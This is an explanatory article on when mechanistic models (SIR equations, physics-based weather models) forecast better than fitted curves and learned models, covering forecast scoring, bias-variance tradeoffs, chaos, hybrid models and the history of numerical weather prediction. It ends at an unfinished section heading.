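# When mechanistic models forecast better than curve fitting: weather, epidemics, drugs, materials and AI

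## What is the difference between a mechanistic model and a fitted curve?

A mechanistic model uses equations or rules to represent the parts and processes that produce an outcome, such as moving air in a weather model or infection and recovery in an epidemic model. A phenomenological model describes how the outcome has behaved without representing what produces it. Curve fitting, time-series statistics and most machine learning are phenomenological. Forecasters use both approaches, often for the same quantity, in weather prediction, epidemiology, drug discovery and materials science. The same choice has come up in artificial intelligence, where a forecaster can extend a measured trend or try to work out what happens inside a neural network.

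Epidemics make a convenient first example, because either kind of model can draw much the same curve of cases.

### One epidemic, two descriptions

The standard mechanistic model of an epidemic goes back to Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. It sorts a population into susceptible people (S), who can still catch the disease, infected people (I), who can pass it on, and removed people (R), who have died or recovered with immunity. Many authors read the R as "recovered". In the modern notation of Earn, Park and Bolker (2024), in *Fitting Epidemic Models to Data*, the equations are:

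dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Each left-hand side is the rate at which a group grows or shrinks. The term βSI is the rate of new infections. It rises with the number of people who can transmit the disease and the number who can still catch it, and the transmission rate β sets how easily the disease passes between them. The removal rate γ sets how fast people stop being infectious. If γ is 0.4 per day, people stay infectious for 2.5 days on average.

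Infections increase while βS is larger than γ, meaning that each infected person infects more than one other. At the start, when all N people are susceptible, that number is βN/γ, the basic reproduction number or R₀. Each new infection removes someone from S. Once βS drops below γ, the epidemic shrinks, and it ends with some people never infected. The peak date follows from the rates and the starting numbers, so the modeller doesn't enter it.

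Now the same epidemic as a fitted curve. Let C be the total number of cases so far. The logistic model, one of several that Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, sets beside the SIR equations, is:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

In the logistic curve, cases (C) grow at rate r at first and level off at a final total K. A more flexible version, the Richards model, raises C/K to a fitted power so that the slowdown can come earlier or later. The logistic equation resembles SIR in having a growth term and a term that slows growth. But SIR infections slow because infected people meet fewer people they can infect, whereas logistic growth slows because C is approaching K, which is whichever number makes the curve fit best.

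If a city halves contacts between its residents, an SIR modeller can halve β and run the equations again. The logistic curve has no term for contacts, so its user has to wait for new case counts and refit it. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver says the practical value of a mechanistic model is that it lets people answer more questions about what would happen under different conditions. He also says that prediction does not require a mechanistic model. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets without describing why they move.

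A model can also have a mechanism in it and have the wrong one. Kermack and McKendrick could not solve their equations for R as an explicit function of time, so they derived an approximation for small epidemics and compared it with weekly plague deaths in Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906:

deaths per week = 890 sech²(0.2t − 3.4)

The function sech² is a symmetrical bell shape, here with a height of 890 and a peak in week 17. The curve roughly followed the deaths, and Bacaër (2012) writes in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay* that its plot became the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology. But someone with no theory of infection could have fitted the same three numbers. Earn and colleagues did so by least squares (choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data) and got 875, 0.19 and 3.37.

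Inferring the properties of the disease from the curve is harder, because the SIR model behind it has four unknowns (β, γ and the starting numbers of susceptible and infected people) and the curve supplies only three numbers. Earn and colleagues had to assume the fourth. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data can determine a model's parameters. If one person was initially infected in a city of one million, the 1927 fit implies that people stayed infectious for under two days and that only about 53,300 residents were susceptible at the start. Bacaër judged the implied values quite unrealistic. He also pointed out that plague followed a seasonal pattern in Bombay every year from 1897 until at least 1911, so the 1906 epidemic ended because of the season, not because too few people were left to infect. A forecaster who believed the fitted mechanism would have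 been surprised when plague returned in 1907. Kermack and McKendrick had warned readers not to infer the real rates from their curve.

A mechanistic model can be useful even when its mechanism is partly wrong. Ma simulated an epidemic in which people pass through a latent stage before becoming infectious, then used several models to estimate its early growth rate from weekly cases. The logistic and Richards curves gave steady estimates as long as the data stopped at the peak. The SIR model gave steady estimates over the whole epidemic, although it has no latent stage. This was a test of estimation on one simulated outbreak, so it doesn't show which model would have forecast better.

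### A matter of degree

Few working models are purely mechanistic or purely statistical. Mechanistic models have fitted parameters, and modellers often estimate β from the same case counts a statistician would use. Statistical models can also include knowledge of the subject. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, describe a widely used regression model that splits incidence into an endemic part, an epidemic part and a part for spread between places, which is a rough theory of transmission.

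Researchers disagree on how to classify particular models. Ma classes the logistic curve as phenomenological, while *Modeling the COVID-19 spread, a case study of Egypt* classes it as mechanistic. Both classifications have some merit. The extra exponent in the Richards curve has no obvious biological meaning, yet it corresponds one-to-one to the reproduction number of an SIR model. In cell biology, Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, started from a mechanistic model of a signalling pathway with 48 parameters and removed those that could not be identified from the behaviour of interest. This left one parameter, the ratio between how fast the pathway responds and how fast it recovers, which they could still write in terms of the original reaction rates. Craver's continuum, which runs from black boxes to complete descriptions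 of a mechanism, seems closer to practice than two separate categories.

A hybrid model combines mechanistic equations with parts learned from data. One example is the physics-informed neural network. Training penalises the network for deviating from the data and for violating equations supplied in advance, such as those that describe how an epidemic spreads.

Large neural networks without such equations are harder to classify. Lauer and colleagues class them as statistical because they too use patterns in past incidence to forecast future incidence. In weather forecasting, a physics-based model solves the equations of atmospheric motion and heat, while a learned model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere, and its developers need not write those equations into it. The classification is disputed because a network that predicts the atmosphere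 well may have learned some of its dynamics. Accurate predictions cannot settle this, just as they could not show that Ptolemy's model matched the real solar system. On Craver's account, the components of an explanatory model have to correspond to components of the real system, so someone would have to look inside the network and find that correspondence.

A model that has captured the process should lose less accuracy on out-of-distribution cases, those outside the range or kind on which it was fitted, so good performance on them is weak evidence that it has. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to classify models by how people built them. Most neural networks then count as phenomenological, even if some have learned a little physics.

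People can also forecast the behavior of networks themselves. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a network's error to its size, training data or computing power. Like the logistic curve, it is phenomenological. A mechanistic model starts from circuits, which are sets of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### How to compare two forecasts

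An error means little on its own. Missing a hurricane's position by 50 miles is poor for tonight and excellent for five days from now. So the first thing a comparison needs is a baseline, a simple forecast such as "no change" that any useful model must beat. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the US National Hurricane Center's review of its 2025 season, give the formula:

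skill (%) = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_b is the baseline's error and e_f is the forecast's. If the baseline misses by 100 miles and the forecast by 60, skill is 40%. A forecast worse than the baseline has negative skill. For storm tracks, the Center's baseline is a statistical model called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms but no information about the present atmosphere.

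A forecast's error and its skill can both increase with lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. In the Atlantic in 2025, the Center's average track error grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours. Its skill rose from 52% at 12 hours to 72% at 48 because the baseline's error grew faster than the forecasts' error. A model can therefore do better than the baseline at one lead time and worse at another, and an average over all lead times may hide both results.

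Leaving out the baseline can change what a study appears to show. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts one to four weeks ahead from a hybrid and a mechanistic model built on the same epidemic equations. In artificial epidemics the mechanistic model was slightly more accurate. On deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave the hybrid had lower errors, but both models did worse than a simple benchmark with no epidemiology in it. Both models were deliberately minimal, with no information about interventions or people's movements, so the London result is weak evidence against better-equipped models of either kind.

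The usual measure for forecasts of a single number is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss regardless of direction. Many forecasts give a range instead, and then a score has to reward narrow ranges without encouraging false confidence. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the method that COVID-19 forecasters adopted. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its score, where lower is better, is:

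interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 40 to 100 hospital admissions, so α is 0.2. If 70 people are admitted, the score is the interval's width, 60. If 130 are admitted, the miss of 30 is multiplied by 10 and added to the width, so the score is 360. A more cautious forecaster who gave 20 to 140 would score 120 in either case.

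The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the error of the median forecast m, for an outcome y:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score)ₖ] / (K + ½)

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, used eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%. The resulting score has the same units as the data and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so it can be used directly in the skill formula. It is also a proper score, which means forecasters gain nothing by reporting something other than what they believe. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

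Even so, the choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues compared a forecast centred on 60 cases with a narrower one centred on 80, when 190 cases occurred. The second had the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because it was closer. The first had the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability assigned to the exact outcome, because its wider spread gave 190 slightly more probability. For someone planning hospital beds, closeness is probably the better criterion.

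Forecasters make real-time forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and hindcasts afterwards, for past dates. Lauer and colleagues note that hindcasting is not, strictly speaking, forecasting. The London comparison was a hindcast. Each round used only death counts up to that week, which is good practice, but the models also took fixed values from published research, including the infection's fatality rate by age, for which forecasters in February 2020 had no settled figures. Hindcasts also tend to use cleaned-up data, while real-time forecasters have to work with incomplete reports. In Thailand, the health ministry had received 75% of reports of dengue haemorrhagic fever within ten weeks of infection, so real-time forecasters ignored the most recent twelve weeks of counts.

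People who already know the outcomes are also tempted to keep the model that best matches them. Lauer and colleagues tried 202 statistical models of annual dengue in 76 Thai provinces. The model that fitted the years 2000 to 2009 most closely had 14 predictors. A five-predictor model did best in cross-validation, in which they left out each of those years in turn and predicted it from the rest. But on the years 2010 to 2014, which they had held back, a model with one predictor beat the five-predictor model. Its error was about 20% below that of a baseline that used each province's ten-year median.

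A fair comparison also tests all models on the same cases. The Hurricane Center leaves the season's first two storms out of its main 2025 track comparison because one of the models was not yet available for them. Errors in neighbouring weeks of one epidemic tend to be correlated, so a large number of forecasts may provide less evidence than it seems to. Many comparisons include an ensemble, which combines several forecasts, either from different models or from one model run with varied inputs. If an ensemble mixes mechanistic and statistical members, its success is not evidence that either type of model is better.

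### Projections and experiments

A scenario projection describes what would happen if given assumptions held. "If schools close on Monday, admissions will peak below 500" is a projection. If schools stay open and admissions reach 900, that outcome does not test the projection. Epidemiologists need to distinguish projections from forecasts more than meteorologists do, because a forecast of a bad outbreak may prompt measures that prevent it, making the forecast look wrong. Mechanistic models are well suited to projections because an intervention can be represented by changing a parameter like β. This advantage should not count as evidence of forecast accuracy.

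Predictions in drug discovery and materials science often have no date attached, unlike those about weather and epidemics, but they are still forecasts because the outcome is unknown. Lauer and colleagues define a forecast as a quantitative statement about something not yet observed, given observed data. They allow the event itself to be in the past, as with last month's unreported cases. A prediction of how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, made before a chemist measures it, fits that definition, and so does a prediction that a crystal nobody has made will be stable. A mechanistic model might calculate the answer from the forces between atoms, while a phenomenological one would learn it from molecules or crystals that laboratories have already measured.

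Similar rules of comparison apply to predictions about molecules. These predictions get harder as a molecule differs more from the known examples, much as weather forecasts get harder with longer lead times. A molecule that differs by a few atoms from a hundred measured ones is an easy case, while one from a new chemical family is a hard case. A baseline could be the guess that a new compound behaves like its closest measured relative. The counterpart of a real-time forecast is a blind test, in which modellers submit their predictions before the laboratory releases its results. Tests on old measurements are hindcasts, which can be misleading because the model's training data may include near-copies of the test molecules.

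## Why can knowing the mechanism help a forecast, and why can it hurt?

A forecaster who knew the exact equations for a system, the right value for every rate in them and the exact starting state could predict the system's future by running the equations forward. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, similarly claims that access to the governing equations would arguably yield theoretically optimal forecasts. In practice, forecasters work with proposed equations, estimate the rates from noisy data and usually measure only part of the starting state. Each shortfall adds error, and the total is sometimes larger than the error of a method that ignores the mechanism.

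### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine that the same process could run many times with different chance events, and that a forecaster fitted the same kind of model to the data from each run. The forecasts would differ from run to run. Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome. Variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their own average. Noise is the variation in the outcome that no model could predict from the same information. For squared errors the three add up, provided the noise in the outcome is independent of the data behind the forecast:

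expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose a hospital's daily admissions vary unpredictably with a standard deviation of 5, so the noise term is 25. A model with the wrong structure has a bias of 8, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 3, so its expected squared error is 64 + 9 + 25 = 98. A model with the right structure has no bias, but its parameters are hard to estimate and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 10. Its expected squared error is 0 + 100 + 25 = 125, so the wrong model forecasts better. Four times as much data would typically halve both models' standard deviations, reducing the expected squared error to 50 for the right model and about 91 for the wrong one.

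Mechanistic equations can reduce variance by ruling out most of the curves that would otherwise fit the data. Gilpin (2023) describes physical structure inside a learned model the same way in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*. But if the equations are wrong, restricting the curves adds bias that more data won't remove. Equations with many unknown parameters also add variance.

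The noise term depends partly on what people have measured, because the effects of unmeasured variables end up in it. In *Noise, nonlinearity, and model-free prediction* (2018), the ecologist Stephan Munch points out that ecologists often blame random variation in populations on the weather, although the models that predict weather are deterministic. If a fish population depends on a predator that nobody counts, the predator's effect looks random. Adding an equation for the predator does not solve this by itself, because the modeller then needs a starting number of predators.

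### The same early growth, two different peaks

Take a city of one million people with 100 infected, and the SIR equations from the previous section. At first each infected person infects 0.4 others a day (βN in those equations). The recovery rate γ is 0.2 a day, so people stay infectious for five days on average. Early on, infections grow at the difference between these rates, 0.2 a day. Someone who fits an exponential to the early counts gets:

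I(t) = 100 e^(0.2t)

The exponential curve passes the city's whole population of one million on about day 46. The SIR model starts with the same growth but peaks on about day 45, with 15% of the city infected. The exponential's error is bias, which no amount of early data would correct, because the formula has no term for running out of susceptible people. A logistic curve would at least level off, but its final total K has almost no effect on early cases, so K can barely be estimated from them.

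Now change the rates to 0.25 and 0.05. The difference is still 0.2, so the early growth is the same. The peak, however, depends on the ratio of the two rates, the basic reproduction number R₀:

largest share infected at once = 1 − (1 + ln R₀) / R₀

With R₀ = 2 the peak is 15%. With R₀ = 5, which the new rates imply, it is 48%.

| | Fitted exponential | SIR, rates 0.4 and 0.2 | SIR, rates 0.25 and 0.05 |
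|---|---|---|---|
| Infected on day 20 | 5,460 | 5,340 | 5,410 |
| Peak | none | 153,000, about day 45 | 478,000, about day 54 |
| Average infectious period | none | 5 days | 20 days |
| If contacts halve on day 20 | no term for contacts | growth stops | infections double about every 9 days |

On day 20 the two SIR runs differ by a little over 1%, much less than the usual error in case reports. The SIR structure helps by ruling out the exponential's forecast, but hospital planners using those reports would still not know whether to prepare for 153,000 simultaneous infections or 478,000. This is the identifiability problem again. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model*, a paper on COVID-19, treats it as the main limitation of mechanistic epidemic models, which have relatively many parameters to determine from epidemiological data.

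More weeks of the same early counts would help very little, but it would help a lot if doctors followed a few dozen patients to see whether they stay infectious for closer to five days or twenty.

### When policy changes

The last row of the table illustrates the usual argument for mechanistic models. An SIR modeller can represent halved contacts by halving β, while a fitted curve has no corresponding parameter. But halving contacts stops the growth under one set of rates and only slows it under the other, so predicting the effect also requires the right values for the other parameters.

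A fitted relation may forecast well for years and then fail once a government relies on it to choose a policy. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments were using models made of fitted relations between quantities such as inflation and unemployment. Lucas argued that these relations came from people's decisions under the policies they expected. For example, past data might show lower unemployment when inflation is high. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, firms and workers come to expect higher inflation and set prices and wages accordingly, so the old relation no longer holds. Lucas wanted models built on things that policy changes less, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

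Ecologists have a similar concern about using a model outside the conditions in which they fitted it. In *Better Model Transfers Require Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Bouchet, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argue that ecologists need to know the underlying mechanisms to transfer models to new conditions more successfully.

The critique also applies to mechanistic models when a parameter reflects behaviour. In the SIR model, β combines the biology of transmission with how often people meet. If residents start avoiding each other because deaths are rising, β falls without a government order. If schools close but teenagers meet in shopping centres instead, β falls by less than the modeller assumed. The parameter needs to stay fixed when policy changes, and an equation's biological interpretation doesn't guarantee that it will.

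### Chaos and the starting state

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so a small error in the starting state quickly makes a forecast inaccurate, even when the equations and parameters are correct. Two states a small distance d apart will be about d·e^(λt) apart after time t. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to define the Lyapunov exponent λ. The inverse of λ, called the Lyapunov time, is how long a gap takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

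The logistic map is a simple example. It is a step-by-step relative of the logistic curve, and ecologists use it for populations that they count once a generation:

N(t+1) = r·N(t)·(1 − N(t)/K)

With r = 3.7 and K = 1, a population that starts at 0.300 reaches 0.746 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.303 reaches 0.531. An ecologist who knew the exact equation but made a 1% error in the first count would therefore forecast the tenth generation badly wrong.

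At long lead times the true model can even forecast worse than a constant, as Hartig and Dormann (2013) show in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*. If the population varies with a standard deviation of σ, always forecasting its mean gives a typical error of σ. A long-range forecast from the chaotic model varies just as much but is unrelated to the actual population, so its typical error is √(σ² + σ²), or about 1.41σ. This gives the true model a skill of −41% relative to forecasting the mean. Averaging many runs from slightly different starting states would bring the forecast back towards the mean and remove most of this extra error.

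Errors in the equations and the parameters can grow in the same way. Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi (2026), in *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*, give a standard bound for a forecast that starts from the exact state:

error at time t ≤ (δ/L)·(e^(Lt) − 1)

Here δ is the combined error from the model's structure and parameters, and L is a limit on how strongly the system's rate of change responds to a change in its state. If L is 0.2 per day, the bound at four weeks is 88 times the bound at one week. This is a worst case, and errors may shrink instead in a system that returns to equilibrium.

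### The correct model loses, then wins

In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* (2013), Perretti, Munch and Sugihara used four ecological models to simulate chaotic populations. Methods that assume no particular equations forecast these populations better than the correct equations fitted to noisy counts.

A typical method of this kind takes the last few observations, finds the stretches of the record that most resemble them and averages what came next. It can work even when most of the system is unmeasured, because a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows that enough past values of one variable can stand in for the missing ones.

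Hartig and Dormann objected that the equations had forecast worse because of how the researchers fitted them. They repeated the test for the logistic map with r = 3.7 and roughly 20% measurement error, fitting to the first 50 steps of each simulated series and forecasting the next 50. The original fitting method gave values of r that were too low, in the range where the population is stable, and treated the leftover variation as measurement error. This happens because, as the 1.41σ result shows, a stable wrong model is closer to the data on average over a long series than a chaotic correct model that has drifted out of step.

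To fix this, they cut the 50 steps into ten pieces of five and estimated a separate starting population for each piece. The estimates of r became nearly unbiased, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those from the true parameters. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues helped explain why short pieces are easier to fit. They proved that, for a chaotic system, the error surface that a fitting algorithm searches becomes exponentially rougher as the fitting window lengthens, so the algorithm has more places to get stuck. They recommend the shortest possible window when the equations are perfect and the data have no noise, but a window can be too short if the data are noisy or the equations are imperfect.

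Hartig and Dormann concluded that the correct model beat the model-free methods at short lead times. They compared their model's errors with the published errors of those methods, which they did not run themselves. They tested only the simplest of the four models and conjectured that the others would behave similarly. Their forecasts, like the original ones, started from the true population size, which field ecologists do not know.

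Perretti and colleagues replied that the correct model is itself a myth, because real dynamics differ from any model of them. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, a later response to the dispute, separates the problem of unstable fitting under chaos from the mismatch between model and reality. Hartig and Dormann dealt with the fitting problem, at least for the logistic map, which is enough to undercut the claim in the 2013 title. The reply from Perretti and colleagues is about the mismatch, which better fitting can't fix.

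Fisheries illustrate the practical case for the reply, because nobody knows the true equations for a wild fish population. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), Sugihara's team reported that a model-free method predicted the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other method. The method also showed that sea surface temperature helped to predict the fish population, although the two have no simple correlation. The forecast was for a real population, but it covered only one year's run.

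### Replacing part of the mechanism

Forecasters can also keep the equations they trust and replace the rest. *Hybrid modeling and prediction of dynamical systems* (Hamilton, Lloyd and Flores, 2017) tested this on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos in which three equations describe a simplified convecting fluid. The study simulated 500 noisy observations of each variable and compared three methods: the full equations, a model-free method based on similar past stretches of data, and a hybrid that used the model-free method for one variable and the equations for the other two.

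They then varied the accuracy of the initial parameter guesses from which the fitting algorithm starts. At 80% uncertainty, meaning the guesses were scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 80% of that value, the full equations did very badly. The hybrid gave the best short-term forecasts of the two variables it modelled mechanistically. The full equations still did worse than the hybrid at 50% uncertainty, but outperformed it at 20%.

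The error came from poorly estimated parameters. For one parameter with a true value of 10, the full model's estimates at 80% uncertainty averaged 8.03 (standard deviation 4.81), while the hybrid's averaged 9.77 (standard deviation 0.75). At 20% uncertainty, the full model's estimates averaged 10.06 (standard deviation 0.95). Dropping an equation to make the hybrid removed one unknown parameter and made the others easier to estimate. This is a bias-variance tradeoff, in which the hybrid had less of the correct structure but much lower variance.

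All of these fits used the same amount of data, so the observations probably contained enough information to determine the parameters, and the algorithm failed to find them from a poor starting point. A better search might have made the full model work, as splitting the series did for the logistic map.

The same study also tested the methods on a real population, the flour beetle, whose adults and larvae eat the young. Hamilton and colleagues used 21 laboratory data sets with counts of larvae, pupae and adults every two weeks. They fitted the models to 74 weeks of data and forecast the next eight weeks. At 80% uncertainty, the full model's errors were again far larger than the model-free method's. The hybrid improved on the model-free method for pupae two weeks ahead and for adults four weeks ahead, after which the two were hard to tell apart. At 50% uncertainty, the full model roughly matched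 the hybrid. The initial guesses were centred on parameter values from an earlier fit to the same experiments, which gave the full model and the hybrid an advantage that would not be available for a new species.

### Large learned models on chaotic systems

Gilpin compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems. The strongest were large neural networks designed for general sequences, which don't assume that the data came from a dynamical system. On average, the best models' forecasts stayed useful for about 14 Lyapunov times. A forecast counted as useful until its average percentage error reached 50 on a scale that runs to 200. About 5 Lyapunov times was typical before large learned models became common.

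Over 14 Lyapunov times, a small error grows by a factor of about 1.2 million, so these forecasts need an almost perfect starting state, which simulated data without measurement noise can provide. If a forecaster knows the starting state only to within 1%, the error grows as large as the state itself in fewer than five Lyapunov times, whether the model is a neural network or the true equations. The 14-Lyapunov-time result therefore doesn't show that weather or wildlife can be forecast that far ahead.

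The methods Gilpin calls physics-based did relatively better when data or computing power were scarce. Two of them improved quickly as data were added to short training records, but the large networks overtook them as the records grew. This fits the variance argument, since built-in structure matters most when there is little data to take its place. One general-purpose network, NBEATS, was an exception because it did well with both short and long records.

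None of the 24 methods had the true equations. The "physics-based" methods used a form suited to dynamical systems in general, such as a network that learns a rate of change. One of them happened to include squared terms and products of variables, and most of the 135 systems had such terms in their equations. Gilpin's comparison is evidence that large learned models can beat methods built on general assumptions about dynamics, but it provides little evidence about whether they can beat a modeller who has the right equations.

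### Parameters that change over time

A model that lets some parameters change over time falls between fixed equations and a free-form network. Chakraborty and colleagues started with a library of candidate terms and used regression to keep the few that best accounted for the observed rates of change. They let some coefficients vary over time and predicted their future values from weather with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They call the result mechanistic, but it is closer to a hybrid because its terms were chosen by regression.

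They tested the method on two simulated systems and two sets of field data, forecasting up to a month ahead. They compared it with fixed coefficients, a CNN-LSTM neural network and gradient boosting, another method built from decision trees. The table gives the mean absolute error for one series from each data set, as a percentage of that series' range.

| Series | Varying coefficients | Fixed coefficients | Neural network | Gradient boosting |
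|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people, simulated SIR | 9.9 | 14.0 | over 21 | about 21 |
| Consumers, simulated ecosystem | 3.9 | 3.9 | about 18.5 | about 18.0 |
| Methane near oil-sands ponds | 12.0 | 24.5 | over 25 | over 16 |
| Cyanobacteria in Alberta lakes | 3.0 | 3.3 | about 2.2 | about 10.8 |

Letting the coefficients vary helped with the simulated epidemic, in which transmission rose and fell over the year, but made no difference for the consumers, whose rates were constant. The comparison is fair because both versions had the same library of terms and the same data.

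The comparison with the neural network is much weaker evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues gave the network outside variables such as temperature and wind but no past values of the series it had to forecast, while the equations started from the current value. In the two simulated systems, an epidemic and an ecosystem, the weather was simulated separately and had no effect on either, so the network could hardly do better than predict values near the average. The study doesn't include a "no change" baseline, so we can't tell how much of the equations' advantage came simply from having the current value.

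*Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, a paper on predicting how cells respond to drugs, sets out a stricter test. The comparison model should have the same size, training data, tuning and amount of computing as the mechanistic model, and lack only the biological rules.

The network did better on cyanobacteria, the microbes behind toxic algal blooms, despite this handicap. Its inputs were at least relevant here, since weather affects blooms. But the difference was only 0.8 percentage points across five monthly observations, which could easily be chance.

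The paper's abstract also reports forecast errors below 6%, but these come from settings that the researchers picked after seeing which did best on the test periods. The errors in the table come from settings they chose using earlier validation data, and several are well above 6%.

In a broader controlled test, *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 mechanistic and statistical models on forecasts of hospital admissions 7 and 14 days ahead, and found no overall winner. The outbreaks came from Covasim, which simulates transmission between individual people, with settings chosen to make the admission curves as varied as possible. Every model was the best on some forecasts and the worst on others. Data generated by a transmission process should have favoured the mechanistic models, but a model with a few compartments still simplifies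 a simulated population of individuals.

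## How did physical equations overtake pattern matching in weather forecasting?

A century ago, forecasters plotted the latest observations on a map and assumed each storm would keep moving at its recent speed. They also drew on local experience and searched for old maps that resembled the new one. Benjamin, Brown and colleagues call this an empirical process with little skill in *100 Years of Progress in Forecasting and NWP Applications*. In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics instead. Such calculations took about sixty years to become more accurate than experienced forecasters' predictions.

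### Forecasting from look-alike days

Britain's Meteorological Office kept an Index of Weather Maps, in which staff had sorted old charts into categories. Forecasters looked up earlier maps that resembled the current one, called analogues, and checked what weather had followed. The model-free methods in the previous section work similarly and did well on simulated animal populations, so it isn't obvious that analogues should fail for weather.

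Pattern matching fails because too many features of the weather have to match. Suppose that any two days have a 1 in 10 chance of agreeing on one feature, and that the features are independent. If three features matter, a forecaster would have to search about 1,000 days of records to find a match. If twelve matter, the forecaster would need about a trillion days of records, or 2.7 billion years. The atmosphere, unlike a few interacting species, can't be described with a handful of numbers.

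In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched real weather data for analogues, or states that closely resemble each other. According to *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, he used five years of observations at three pressure levels and compared more than 400,000 pairs of states from the same time of year in different years. The closest pair still differed by more than half as much as an average pair, and the smallest differences then grew by nearly 10% a day. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* reports a later calculation by Huug van den Dool that it would take about 10³⁰ years to observe two flow patterns that matched across the Northern Hemisphere to within measurement error. Both results concern very large areas. A match over one small region, for a forecast a few hours ahead, is easier to find because fewer features have to match.

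The most famous failure of analogues came in June 1944, when three Allied teams disagreed about the weather for the Normandy landings. Irving Krick's team used only analogues, and Benjamin and colleagues report that it opposed the correct decision to postpone the invasion from 5 June. Its opponents reasoned about fronts and winds higher in the atmosphere, but they didn't solve equations either. The episode therefore favours physical understanding over analogues, but it is only one forecast and isn't evidence about computation.

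### How a physics-based model works

Bjerknes planned to determine the present state of the atmosphere from observations, then use the laws of physics to calculate how it changes. He listed seven variables (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind) and seven equations to determine them. Lynch (2007) notes in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* that Bjerknes mistakenly included the second law of thermodynamics where he needed an equation for water.

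Weather services now carry out the first step by data assimilation, which combines new observations with the model's previous forecast for the same moment. For a single number, and if the two errors are independent and average zero, the best weighted average is:

estimate = forecast + w × (observation − forecast)

w = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

Here σ_f and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Suppose the last forecast gave 10°C for a town, with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer reads 13°C, with a typical error of 1°C. Then w is 0.8 and the estimate is 12.4°C. Its typical error is about 0.9°C, smaller than that of either the forecast or the thermometer.

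A real system makes this correction for the whole globe at once. In 2006 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) described the atmosphere with about 300 million numbers. It searched for a starting state from which the model's run would stay close to the observations from a 12-hour window. Instruments measure only a small part of the atmosphere directly, so the previous forecast fills most of the gaps. The equations therefore improve the starting state as well as the forecast made from it.

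The model then advances this state in short steps on a three-dimensional grid:

new value = old value + time step × rate of change

The equations supply the rate of change. One contribution to a change in temperature, for example, comes from wind carrying warmer or colder air:

rate of change of temperature = −(wind speed) × (change in temperature per unit of distance along the wind)

If air arrives at 10 metres per second from a place 100 km away that is 1°C colder, the temperature falls by 0.36°C an hour. A forecaster with a map can calculate this. But the wind also changes, partly because of the temperature differences it moves around, and Lynch argues that human forecasters can't work out the combined effect by intuition. A computer recalculates every rate after each time step.

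In the simplest numerical schemes, halving the horizontal grid spacing requires eight times the computing. The model then has four times as many columns of air, and it needs twice as many time steps because the fastest wave must not cross more than about one grid cell per step.

For clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a grid cell, modellers use formulas called parameterisations, which estimate the average effect of these processes from the conditions in the cell. A formula might estimate cloud cover from average humidity and temperature, for instance. Developers usually tune these formulas against data, as Ben-Bouallègue (2026) points out in *What is a realistic forecast?*, so a physics-based model contains some curve fitting. The formulas matter a great deal to the public. The UK's first useful computer forecasts of rain came only in 1972, from a model with a detailed set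 of them.

The last step is to repeat the forecast from slightly different starting states. The atmosphere is chaotic, so if observations can't distinguish between several nearly identical starting states, they can't show which outcome to expect (Lorenz, 1975). Forecasting centres have therefore run these sets of forecasts, called ensembles, since the early 1990s. The ECMWF ensemble of 2006 had 51 members. If 40 of them produce rain in Dublin on Friday, a forecaster can put the chance of rain at roughly 78%. ECMWF also varies the parameterisations at random, because clouds with the same average cover can be arranged in many ways, with different effects on sunlight and heat (van Oldenborgh, Balmaseda and colleagues, 2005, *Did the ECMWF seasonal forecast model outperform statistical ENSO forecast models*).

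### Sixty years from proposal to advantage

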